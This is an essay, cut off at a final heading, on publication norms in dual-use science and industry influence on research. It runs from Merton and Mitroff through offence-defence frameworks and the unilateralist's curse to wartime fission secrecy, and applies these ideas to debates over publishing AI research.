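# Publication norms for dual-use science and industry influence on research: the history, and its use in debates about AI

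## What norms govern scientific publication, and why do scientists depart from them?

A publication norm is a field's shared expectation about what to publish, when, in how much detail and to whom. In most of science, researchers are expected to publish what they find soon, in enough detail for others to check it, and to make it available to anyone who wants to read it. They often fall short for mundane reasons, such as lack of time or a result too thin to write up. Two other kinds of departure have a longer and more troubled history. Physicists, cryptographers, computer-security researchers and biologists have at times withheld findings because a reader could use them to hurt people. Companies, most notoriously in the tobacco industry, have withheld findings that threatened their business or responded to them by paying for research that supported other conclusions.

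### Merton's four norms

The usual starting point is *The Normative Structure of Science*, a short essay in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942) set out the rules he thought scientists hold themselves to. He was writing in wartime, after the Nazi government had purged the German universities, and he wanted to know what sort of institution science is and what keeps it working. He held that the goal of science is to extend certified knowledge. He called its rules the ethos of science, meaning the values and norms that scientists treat as binding. Nobody had written them down as a code, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague broke one.

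Merton named four norms. Under *universalism*, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person who makes it. His example was the Haber process for making ammonia, invented by Fritz Haber, a German chemist from a Jewish family. No Nuremberg decree could stop the process from working. Under *organised scepticism*, scientists suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and they examine beliefs that a church, a government or an industry would rather they left alone. A journal editor applies this norm by sending a manuscript to the author's rivals before printing it.

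Merton called the common ownership of scientific results *communism*, though most later writers call it *communalism*. He argued that discoveries belong to everyone because they come out of collaboration, past and present, and he called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". The discoverer keeps only recognition. Boyle's law is named after Robert Boyle, but his heirs had no say over who used it. Since scientists gain recognition only by publishing, ambition and duty usually both lead them to publish.

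Merton applied the rule against secrecy strictly, even to Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish hid nothing for gain, and people admired his modesty, but they also disapproved of him. Merton quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley calling such a man selfish and antisocial, and took this to show that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. He made no exception for discoveries that could do harm. In a footnote added after the war, he observed that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work, but he attached the footnote to a remark about scientists' place in society and left the rule on secrecy unqualified.

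Merton saw that the rule that scientists should share their findings conflicts with commerce. Patents give their owners a right to use an invention and, often, a right to let nobody use it. Merton cited an American court's ruling, in a case against the American Bell Telephone Company, that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". The law therefore allowed a company to do what scientists would condemn in a colleague. In response, some scientists patented their own work to make sure that the public could use it. Merton listed Einstein among the scientists who held patents.

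The remaining norm, *disinterestedness*, concerns how science as an institution controls scientists' motives. Merton denied that anyone had good evidence that scientists are unselfish. They act from curiosity, vanity, benevolence and much else, and their work is distinctive because of the control the institution exerts over all these motives. Other experts can test a result, so a scientist who distorts the truth for private advantage risks exposure. Merton believed that fraud was almost absent from science and attributed this to policing by peers. That belief looks too optimistic now, but he also described how such policing fails. Laypeople cannot check a scientific claim for themselves. When scientists deal mainly with a lay public, and qualified colleagues lose control over what gets said, the incentive to evade the norms grows and anyone with an interest can borrow the authority of science.

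Communal ownership and disinterestedness therefore depend on each other. Peers can police only work they can read, so a researcher or company that keeps a result private breaks the first norm and also prevents anyone from enforcing the second.

### Mitroff's counter-norms

If recognition is the only property a scientist can own, then being first is worth a great deal, and Merton treated the quarrels over priority that run through the history of science as a normal result of the system. *Behavior patterns of scientists* (Merton, 1968) returns to this competition through *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir of the discovery of the structure of DNA, which describes the race to beat a champion rival and the effort to get data from reluctant collaborators. The reward for publishing first also gives scientists a reason to say nothing about their work until they are ready to publish.

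Ian Mitroff, an engineer by training who worked in the University of Pittsburgh's business school, took this much further. He studied forty-two of the most prestigious scientists who worked on the lunar rocks, over three and a half years, and published the results as *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). (The American Institute of Physics' catalogue of his tapes and transcripts, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008), gives the number as forty-three.) He interviewed each scientist four times, between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16, to see whether their beliefs about the moon changed as the evidence came back.

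Mitroff's *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, a report for NASA on his study of the Apollo moon scientists, says that the interviewees kept naming the same three colleagues as the most likely to cling to a pet theory whatever the moon rocks showed. Over three years they saw virtually no shift in the three men's positions, yet they also rated them the most creative scientists in the programme. Almost everyone in the sample laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, and one called the disinterested scientist a myth who would not be worth much as a scientist. Several defended bias on the grounds that science needs people who will argue each side of a question hard, and that nobody does so without caring who wins. But one scientist insisted that failing to be objective was different from cheating, and said that a good scientist would still give up a theory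 once the evidence against it became heavy enough.

Mitroff used this material to draw up a list of counter-norms, each opposed to one of the accepted norms. Gilmore's lecture notes, *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023), reproduce much of his table. The counter-norm to universalism is particularism, under which the fate of a claim depends largely on who makes it. For disinterestedness it is interestedness, under which scientists serve their close colleagues before the wider scientific community. For communal ownership it is *solitariness*, under which scientists have property rights in their discoveries, including control over what happens to them, and "secrecy thus becomes a necessary moral act".

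People already knew that scientists hide things from rivals. Mitroff argued that secrecy is also a moral norm in its own right, which scientists can cite to one another in good conscience. Merton had identified norms partly by observing what made scientists indignant. If colleagues sometimes approve of a scientist who guards unpublished data, then by Merton's own test secrecy is a norm too.

This amends Merton more than it refutes him. Mitroff presented the study as support for sociological ambivalence, an idea that Merton himself had developed with Elinor Barber, which holds that an institution can have conflicting norms and that its members feel the pull of both. Mitroff also argued that science needs this conflict. In a passage that Davis (2007) quoted on a librarians' mailing list, Mitroff doubted that science could have arisen on disinterestedness, universalism and communal ownership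 alone, and thought that it would probably collapse if any norm operated without restraint. The interviews are weaker evidence for the claim that science needs the conflict. Mitroff conceded that many of the reasons his scientists gave for their partisanship might be rationalisations, though he thought that even rationalisations show the rules people work by. The group was also small, eminent and unusual. One member told him that lunar physics was untypical of science, because until two years earlier nobody could do experiments on the moon and theorists had run the field. Interviews with these forty-two scientists can show that a counter-norm exists somewhere in science, but not how widely scientists hold it.

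From the 1970s onward, other sociologists went into laboratories, found scientists guarding their ideas and findings, and rejected Merton's norms as a description of how science works, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Merton Redux* (2026) recounts. *Merton Redux* argues that this criticism is misdirected because Merton was prescribing what science should be, with Nazi Germany as the warning. It also sees his norms at work today in peer review and in the conflict-of-interest rules of American research agencies. Harriet Zuckerman, quoted in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, had made the compatible point that norms are standards by which people judge behaviour, and that behaviour may well fall short of them. On that reading, secrecy in a laboratory does not refute Merton. But some people must still follow or enforce the norms, since otherwise they would only be wishes.

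In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe, to a 2021 survey. Most respondents thought that researchers should always or usually share new findings openly with colleagues. Support for disinterestedness was weaker, since a small majority accepted that researchers should at least sometimes change their research interests to get funding. The survey also asked how often respondents had engaged in eight questionable practices, including leaving out findings that might weaken their own theories and failing to declare a conflict of interest. Respondents whose commitment to the norms was one standard deviation stronger reported such practices about 0.15 standard deviations less. Respondents in industry reported them about 0.2 standard deviations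 more than academics did.

These effects are modest and rest on what people were willing to admit, and those who endorse the norms may also want to appear to follow them. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) measured the norms separately among 3,050 volunteers. Universalism and organised scepticism were each associated with fewer questionable practices (coefficients of about −0.14 and −0.15). Communal ownership had a coefficient of −0.04, with a confidence interval that reached zero, so belief in sharing appears to account for little of the effect. Pressure to publish was associated with more questionable practices (0.12).

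### Dual-use research, conflicts of interest and two kinds of secrecy

The scientists Mitroff studied kept secrets mostly from rivals, and usually only until they published. Two other situations strain Merton's norms more heavily and for longer.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus infects human cells may help one reader design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Such research strains the norm of communal ownership, because sharing results with everyone means sharing them with people the author would not want to help.

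A *conflict of interest* is a tie, usually financial, that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. A doctor who takes fees from a drug company and then runs a trial of its drug has a conflict of interest even if the doctor's motives are good and the trial is flawless. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) use the idea this way in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies with tobacco companies as funders of universities. They say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics, but argue that the money distorts research regardless. Conflicts of interest like these put the norm of disinterestedness under strain.

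Writers on dual-use science and writers on industry influence both use the word *disclosure*, but they mean different things by it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is about when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. There, disclosure means making a finding known, and it can range from full publication to none. For Abdalla and Abdalla, it means declaring one's interests, as in the statement at the end of a medical paper. A scientist can do one without the other, by publishing every detail of a study while hiding who paid for it, or by declaring every payment while withholding a damaging result. Publishing a finding lets other people use the knowledge, for good or ill. Declaring an interest, Abdalla and Abdalla argue, only tells readers that a problem exists, and they would rather universities cut back the financial ties.

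There are also two kinds of secrecy, which differ in motive. *Protective secrecy* is withholding a finding to prevent harm to others. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the larger versions, citing the danger that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. *Self-serving secrecy* is withholding a finding because its release would harm whoever withholds it. In the 1950s American tobacco companies privately accepted what studies had shown about smoking and lung cancer, but began sowing doubt about it in public.

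Self-serving secrecy covers a wide range of cases, including some that most colleagues would forgive, such as a lunar scientist withholding data for a few months so that a competitor will not publish first. A decision can also have both self-serving and protective reasons, since a company that keeps a dangerous model from criminals also keeps it from competitors. Merton's rule does not help distinguish these cases because it condemns all suppression alike. Mitroff's solitariness is not much better, because it protects the discoverer's own claim.

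Shevlane and Dafoe brought the history of dual-use science into the debate about AI research in 2020, and Abdalla and Abdalla brought in the history of tobacco in 2021. The same companies now hold dual-use findings and fund the study of their own products. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 set off the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe examine, and OpenAI is also one of the fourteen "Big Tech" firms that Abdalla and Abdalla list.

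## When does publishing a finding help attackers more than defenders?

Protective secrecy makes sense only if publication would help people who want to cause harm more than it would help people trying to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this comparison the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They use "attacker" to mean anyone who would deliberately use a finding to do harm, such as a fraudster or a hostile state, and "defender" to mean anyone who could use it to reduce that harm. The idea comes from the study of war and reached scientific publishing through two earlier attempts to work out when programmers and governments should keep secrets.

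### Offence and defence in war

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), argues that states that would all settle for peace still arm against one another because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also threaten its neighbours. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis suggested judging this by whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

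People can badly misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to go the same way, so both sides saw a reason to strike first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

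Critics of the theory that grew out of his article complained that it had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann responded by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states fare worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate rather than largest, because they then pay for heavy armaments and still fight large wars. That argument depends on each side being able to deter the other by threatening to attack, which a company cannot do to a fraudster.

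### When programmers and governments should keep secrets

Anyone can read a published finding, so it can help both attackers and defenders. In a 2004 article, the American legal scholar Peter Swire considered these two effects separately. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, he began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Computer-security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that hiding how a system works will not protect it, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. Swire favoured openness when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. He called this the open-source paradigm, after software whose code anyone can read. In the military paradigm, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so secrecy is better. Information that would help neither side much is in effect already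 in the public domain, and the hard cases are those where disclosure helps both sides a lot.

He attributed the programmers' preference for openness to how many times an attacker can try. A hidden trap around a military base works well the first time, but a hacker can easily probe a firewall or mass-market software again and again. The hacker learns something from each attempt, so secrets about how the defense works do not last.

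Several security specialists objected. Aitel (2004) told Swire on a mailing list that computer security really is different, because people know when someone has stolen their chair but often don't know when someone has broken into their computer. Defenders who cannot see attacks cannot tell whether attackers already know what a publication would reveal. The security blog Shostack + Friends called Swire's paper great but said he underrated how hard it is to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attack. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in a talk reported by The Register that, under the standard assumptions used to model software reliability, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally. This is a reason not to expect a general answer, since any advantage has to come from how a particular system departs from those assumptions.

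In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. American practice after 2001 leaned heavily towards secrecy. Of the 186 homeland-security officials they surveyed, 67 per cent said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had grown since 2000, and only five said it had shrunk. Shapiro and Siegel thought officials were considering how information would help terrorists but ignoring how it would help everyone else.

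Some information is general data from which a reader could work out weaknesses that nobody has yet noticed. Shapiro and Siegel modelled the release of such data as a race in which the government searches for weak points to fix and terrorists search for weak points to attack. The data speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep looking may find a better target, but they also give the government longer to repair it. Whether release helps the government therefore depends on which side uses the data faster. Shapiro and Siegel expected the government to be faster in most cases, because it can draw on a whole society of analysts, while a small underground cell has almost no capacity for research.

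The researchers Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get through American border checks by degrading their own fingerprints. They also found a remedy, which was to scan more fingers when the prints were poor. Sharing the data privately with chosen experts would not have worked, because the programme's managers had never thought of the problem and so would not have known whom to ask.

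Other information concerns a weakness the government already knows about. Releasing it makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target, but usually also makes the target easier to defend. The case for release is stronger the more likely terrorists are to know already. As a rough test of this, Shapiro and Siegel proposed asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness. Anyone could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals within blocks of the US Capitol. But if airport swabs missed a certain class of explosives, finding that out would take substantial research, so the government would do better to keep quiet. The choice gets harder with several targets, because better protection at one may send attackers to another.

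Shapiro and Siegel's model assumes a government that wants what is best for society, though they admitted that not every official does. They also noticed that secrecy can benefit whoever would have to pay for fixing a vulnerability. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. It left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Secrecy hides such a gap from terrorists, but also from a public that might demand that the owners close it.

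### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe extended this reasoning to scientific research. They asked what one more piece of knowledge would change, whereas Jervis had asked whether attack is easier than defence. The answers can differ. For example, trains full of chemicals may be easy to attack, but an article about them may do more good than harm if every likely attacker already knows about them.

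They start with *counterfactual possession*, the chance that an attacker or defender would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. They warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers, because a government's disinformation unit may have researchers who could do the work unaided, but many other wrongdoers do not. The same question applies to defenders, who learn nothing new from a warning about a technology's one obvious misuse. If a system has many hidden weaknesses, though, learning which one to fix helps them a great deal.

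Publication also makes no difference to people who cannot use it, so the next factor is the *capacity to absorb and apply* the research. Attackers have to come across the paper and understand it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice. Defensive research can also help attackers, who can study a detection system to evade it. Offensive research may be harder to use for defense. For example, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

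The remaining factors concern defenders alone. One is the *resources for finding solutions*, or how many more people and organisations will work on the problem after reading about it. Another is *whether an effective solution exists*. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Some viruses resist vaccines, and nothing protects a city adequately from a nuclear bomb. Defenders can detect but not remove some weaknesses, and in these intermediate cases it matters whether detection is enough to stop or deter the attack.

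The last factor is how hard it is to *spread the solution*. Software can update itself over the internet, and the owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once. A flaw in a mechanical lock, such as the master-key weakness that a computer-security researcher published in 2003, remains until someone changes the locks in each building. Changing people's habits can be harder still. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Even if software could detect fake voices, it might be impractical, since it would have to monitor calls and would flag some ordinary conversations as fraud.

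These factors explain why publishing a software flaw is often good for security, at least once its maker has had time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful about publishing AI research. The factors do not add up to a score, and they say that researchers still need good ways to measure and weigh them. They suggest applying the factors to every available form of disclosure, since a scientist can publish the basic result without the code, or send a tool only to colleagues, and each choice helps different people.

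### The "Goldilocks zone"

More skilled attackers can make better use of a paper, but they are also more likely to have discovered its contents without it. The attackers who gain most from publication are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the scientist publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very able attackers need the paper. This has been called the Einstein case. Ready-made code for breaking into a computer helps even attackers with hardly any skill, such as "script kiddies", who run attacks that other people wrote.

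Different parts of an AI paper can help different people. The idea mostly helps capable people who had just missed it. The code helps less capable people, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, help people who could not afford to train a model themselves. A researcher who publishes the idea but withholds the code therefore mainly delays weaker attackers, along with weaker defenders. The delay may be short, because other researchers often go on to build easier tools.

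### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe restrict their analysis to deliberate misuse. They leave out what they call structural risks, such as unemployment or military instability, which a technology can cause as it spreads even if nobody misuses it. Accidents are also outside the main framework, although an appendix suggests that much of it would apply to careless users too. An important difference is that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, its inventors can fix the technology itself, perhaps before they publish.

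The larger omission is the other benefits of openness, which contributes to economic growth and further research and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A finding might therefore be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe say so explicitly and offer their framework as one input to a decision, so a researcher who decides against publishing only because a finding helps attackers more is misreading them.

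The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This covers accidents as well as attacks. The paper distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous without the details. It also includes attention hazards, where drawing attention to already known information raises the risk. Attention hazards point to a weakness in the notion of counterfactual possession. A would-be attacker may have access to thousands of published facts without knowing which are worth pursuing, and can learn this from a warning meant for defenders.

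### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the factors interact. It is a simplification for illustration, and Shevlane and Dafoe give no such formula. Let *c* be the share of attackers who would get the knowledge anyway, *s* the share of targets that have protection if nobody publishes, and *t* the share that have it if somebody does. Assume that publication gives the knowledge to every attacker, that all attackers are equally active, and that they choose targets at random and succeed only against unprotected ones. Harm is then proportional to c(1 − s) without publication and to (1 − t) with it, so publishing reduces harm only when

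(1 − t) < c(1 − s).

Suppose that without publication, six attackers in ten would have the knowledge (c = 0.6) and no target would be protected (s = 0). Harm would then be 0.6 of the maximum. If the finding is a software flaw and publication leads nine users in ten to install a patch (t = 0.9), harm falls to 0.1. If it is a method of cloning voices and only a fifth of targets can protect themselves (t = 0.2), harm rises to 0.8. With these values of c and s, publication reduces harm only if it leads to more than 40 per cent of targets being protected.

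Under different assumptions, publishing the software flaw can do more harm than good. This happens if fewer than one attacker in ten would have found it, even with nine users in ten patched, or if most users ignore the patch. If the researcher could instead tell the software's maker privately, and the maker would patch the same nine users in ten without explaining why, then s is also 0.9, harm without publication is only 0.06, and publishing makes things slightly worse. The formula also assumes that attackers choose targets at random. If they can pick out unpatched machines, and there are enough for all of them, the patch may save very few victims while publication brings in four more attackers for every six. Finally, the formula ignores timing. Attackers can use the flaw from the day of publication, while the patch takes time to arrive. With the original numbers, publishing still does less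 harm unless more than about 55 per cent of the attacks would happen before the patch arrives.

The verdict on voice cloning is closer, so smaller changes in the assumptions would reverse it. Publishing would help if more than 80 per cent of attackers were going to get the method anyway, or if the warning persuaded more than 40 per cent of companies to ring back before paying anyone. It would also help if the paper were hard to use: total harm would fall below 0.6 if fewer than three in eight of the attackers who lacked the method could apply it after reading about it. The same finding could therefore be safe to publish as a paper but dangerous to publish as a finished tool, because more attackers could use the tool.

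### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The value of c matters a great deal, and researchers disagree about it even for software flaws, where the case for openness looks best. Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers are likely to have the knowledge anyway, because finding a software flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Eric Rescorla, a computer-security researcher, argued in 2005 that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one that an attacker has also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, report that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery supports him, though it does not settle the matter. Both views could be right, because attackers may easily find some flaw but seldom the same one a defender has found. The calculation needs the value of c for that particular flaw, which on Rescorla's account could be far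 below 0.6.

Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of the search for zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, more investment first favours the attacker and then the defender. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker will have A(N − D)/N zero-days on average. With ten flaws and equal effort, that average is 1.6 when each side finds two flaws and 2.5 when each finds five. It then falls to 1.6 at eight finds each and to zero at ten.

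The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. While forces are thin, the attacker can mass troops opposite a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front, no gaps remain. A wall along an entire border is therefore much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border.

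A paper on a better way of finding software flaws raises the investment of both attackers and defenders. Publishing it would mostly help attackers early on, when each side finds only a few of the flaws, and mostly help defenders once they are close to finding nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours defenders because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day.

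Defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they can eventually cover everything, and in some conflicts they cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever surround itself with a wall of defensive missiles, so they expect more missiles on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. They left attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, to later work. Full coverage against those attacks would mean protecting everyone who answers a telephone or opens an email, which looks more like the missile case than the software case.

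### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. In the worked example, this means raising c to 1. Every attacker would get the knowledge whether or not this group published, so publishing would help if it protected anyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should disregard whether others will publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In the example, suppose five groups have each worked out how to clone voices. If all five hold back, harm stays at 0.6. If any of them publishes, it rises to 0.8. A group that expects the others to publish can truthfully say that its own paper adds no harm. But if all five reason this way, they all publish, and harm rises to 0.8.

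The reply is persuasive within a community that can adopt a common rule. Shevlane and Dafoe do count independent discovery by attackers, presumably because a norm can restrain colleagues but not attackers. But some researchers fall between the two. A foreign laboratory or a company that has never accepted the norm will publish regardless of what others decide, and asking what it ought to do will not change c. If such a group is certain to publish next month, holding back delays the warning to defenders by a month and achieves little else. The excuse is reasonable only when it refers to people who will not agree to hold back, and a researcher who wants credit for a discovery has a motive to put everybody in that category.

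### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all five groups accept the rule and sincerely want to avoid harm, they may still release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several well-meaning agents can each act alone on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best for everyone. If the release is in fact dangerous, and each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten groups it is 65 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

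The figure of 41 per cent assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and talk to the same experts will tend to be wrong together, and if they always were, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. But the calculation also assumes that the groups are purely altruistic, and scientists get credit for publishing first, which could raise the chance.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage anyone from acting alone in such cases. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* responds that sensible groups would partly correct the problem themselves. Drawing on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 work on voting, it argues that following one's own judgement is not an equilibrium, because a group that expected the others to do so would do better to act differently. A group's decision to release matters only if all the others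 have held back. If they have, they probably saw a danger, and the group should want more evidence before it goes ahead. This reasoning is sound, but it requires each group to know that the others exist and have the same finding. Secrecy tends to hide this, so groups that don't tell one another what they are withholding will find it hard to learn from one another's restraint.

Another objection is that conformity would have stopped people who are now widely admired. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that a 2013 version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues conceded that Galileo might have had to obey the Church under the principle. The published version still discusses Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, as a case where acting alone did good. History tends to remember the mavericks who turned out to be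 right. Even so, these examples show that the principle is dangerous where the people who want silence are protecting themselves, as a church or a government may be. They are less relevant to a laboratory that has made a virus more contagious, where a mistaken decision to publish could be impossible to undo. But a rule that let any one of the five groups block publication would suppress too much. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding dangerous, the field would suppress 41 per cent of its harmless findings.

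## What happened when physicists and cryptographers were asked to hold back?

In early 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, reported the experiments that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms struck by neutrons. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Several physics laboratories could measure how many neutrons were released, and any one of them could publish the result alone and undo the restraint of all the others. Their position was nearly the one that Bostrom and colleagues later analysed.

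### Szilard's appeal and the answer from Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was now in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to make the measurement soon. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they reached an agreement.

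No cable came for two months, partly because Szilard had trouble persuading his colleagues. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

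In March, Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia both found the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. But Joliot-Curie's group had the same result, and *Nature* printed it on 18 March. At the end of the month Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled Paris to ask for a delay in any further papers. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew of related work at a laboratory in Washington. Szilard tried to reassure them that the Washington group would cooperate. The French group still went ahead, and *Nature* printed their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases on 22 April. By then the Columbia groups had given up and released their own papers.

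The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed this exchange in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). The French physicists believed in open science, wanted credit for being first, and doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. Their reply was an early version of the argument that someone else will publish anyway. The prediction was reasonable but partly self-fulfilling, since the Columbia papers came out only because the French physicists would not wait.

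The April paper had consequences within days. In Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army that recent nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Physicists in Göttingen alerted the education ministry, and in Britain George Thomson began asking the government for uranium. It is harder to say what would have happened if the Paris group had waited. Every nuclear physicist in Europe had read about fission by then, and the neutron measurement was an obvious next step for a competent laboratory. That summer the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article on whether people could use the energy of the nucleus. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, counterfactual possession was high. Waiting would probably have delayed the German physicists by months at most, although it might also have kept their government from taking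 an interest before the war began.

### Breit's committee and the missing papers

In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that American journals send sensitive papers to a committee of the National Research Council before printing them. Luther Eisenhart of Princeton chaired the committee, and Breit ran the part that dealt with uranium. Breit and his colleagues read the manuscripts that editors forwarded. If they saw a danger, they asked the author to delay publication, though they had no legal power to require it.

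Their system did not stop the *Physical Review* from printing a paper in June 1940 by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on a new element they had made from uranium. British physicists, whose country was already at war, protested. From then on American physicists published almost nothing important about fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had already agreed, at Szilard's request, to hold back a paper he had written that May. Several withheld papers appeared in 1946 with the date the journal had received them, so the physicists kept their claim to priority. Merton would have recognised this arrangement, which delayed the sharing of discoveries but preserved the credit for them.

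Breit asked for much the same thing as Szilard had, but conditions were much better. Germany had invaded France, and Halban and Kowarski had fled to Britain, so the laboratory that had refused in 1939 was no longer publishing. Scientists in most of the other leading groups outside Germany now wanted the same side to win. Breit also worked through a few journal editors, whereas Szilard had tried to persuade each laboratory separately. The American government was beginning to pay for the research, which made authors more willing to listen.

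However, the lack of publications also drew attention. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by anything. They reported it in the *Physical Review* in July 1940. Around the beginning of 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to start its own project.

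Flerov's inference was correct, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet agents in Britain had been sending reports about the British project since the autumn of 1941, and Soviet leaders had those reports when they decided to resume uranium research later in 1942. Still, his reasoning shows a weakness in any sudden halt in publication. When a field has been publishing roughly a hundred papers a year, as fission research did in 1939, outsiders can see when the papers stop and infer that somebody thinks the subject is important, which is one of the things the halt is supposed to hide.

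### Did the silence slow anyone down?

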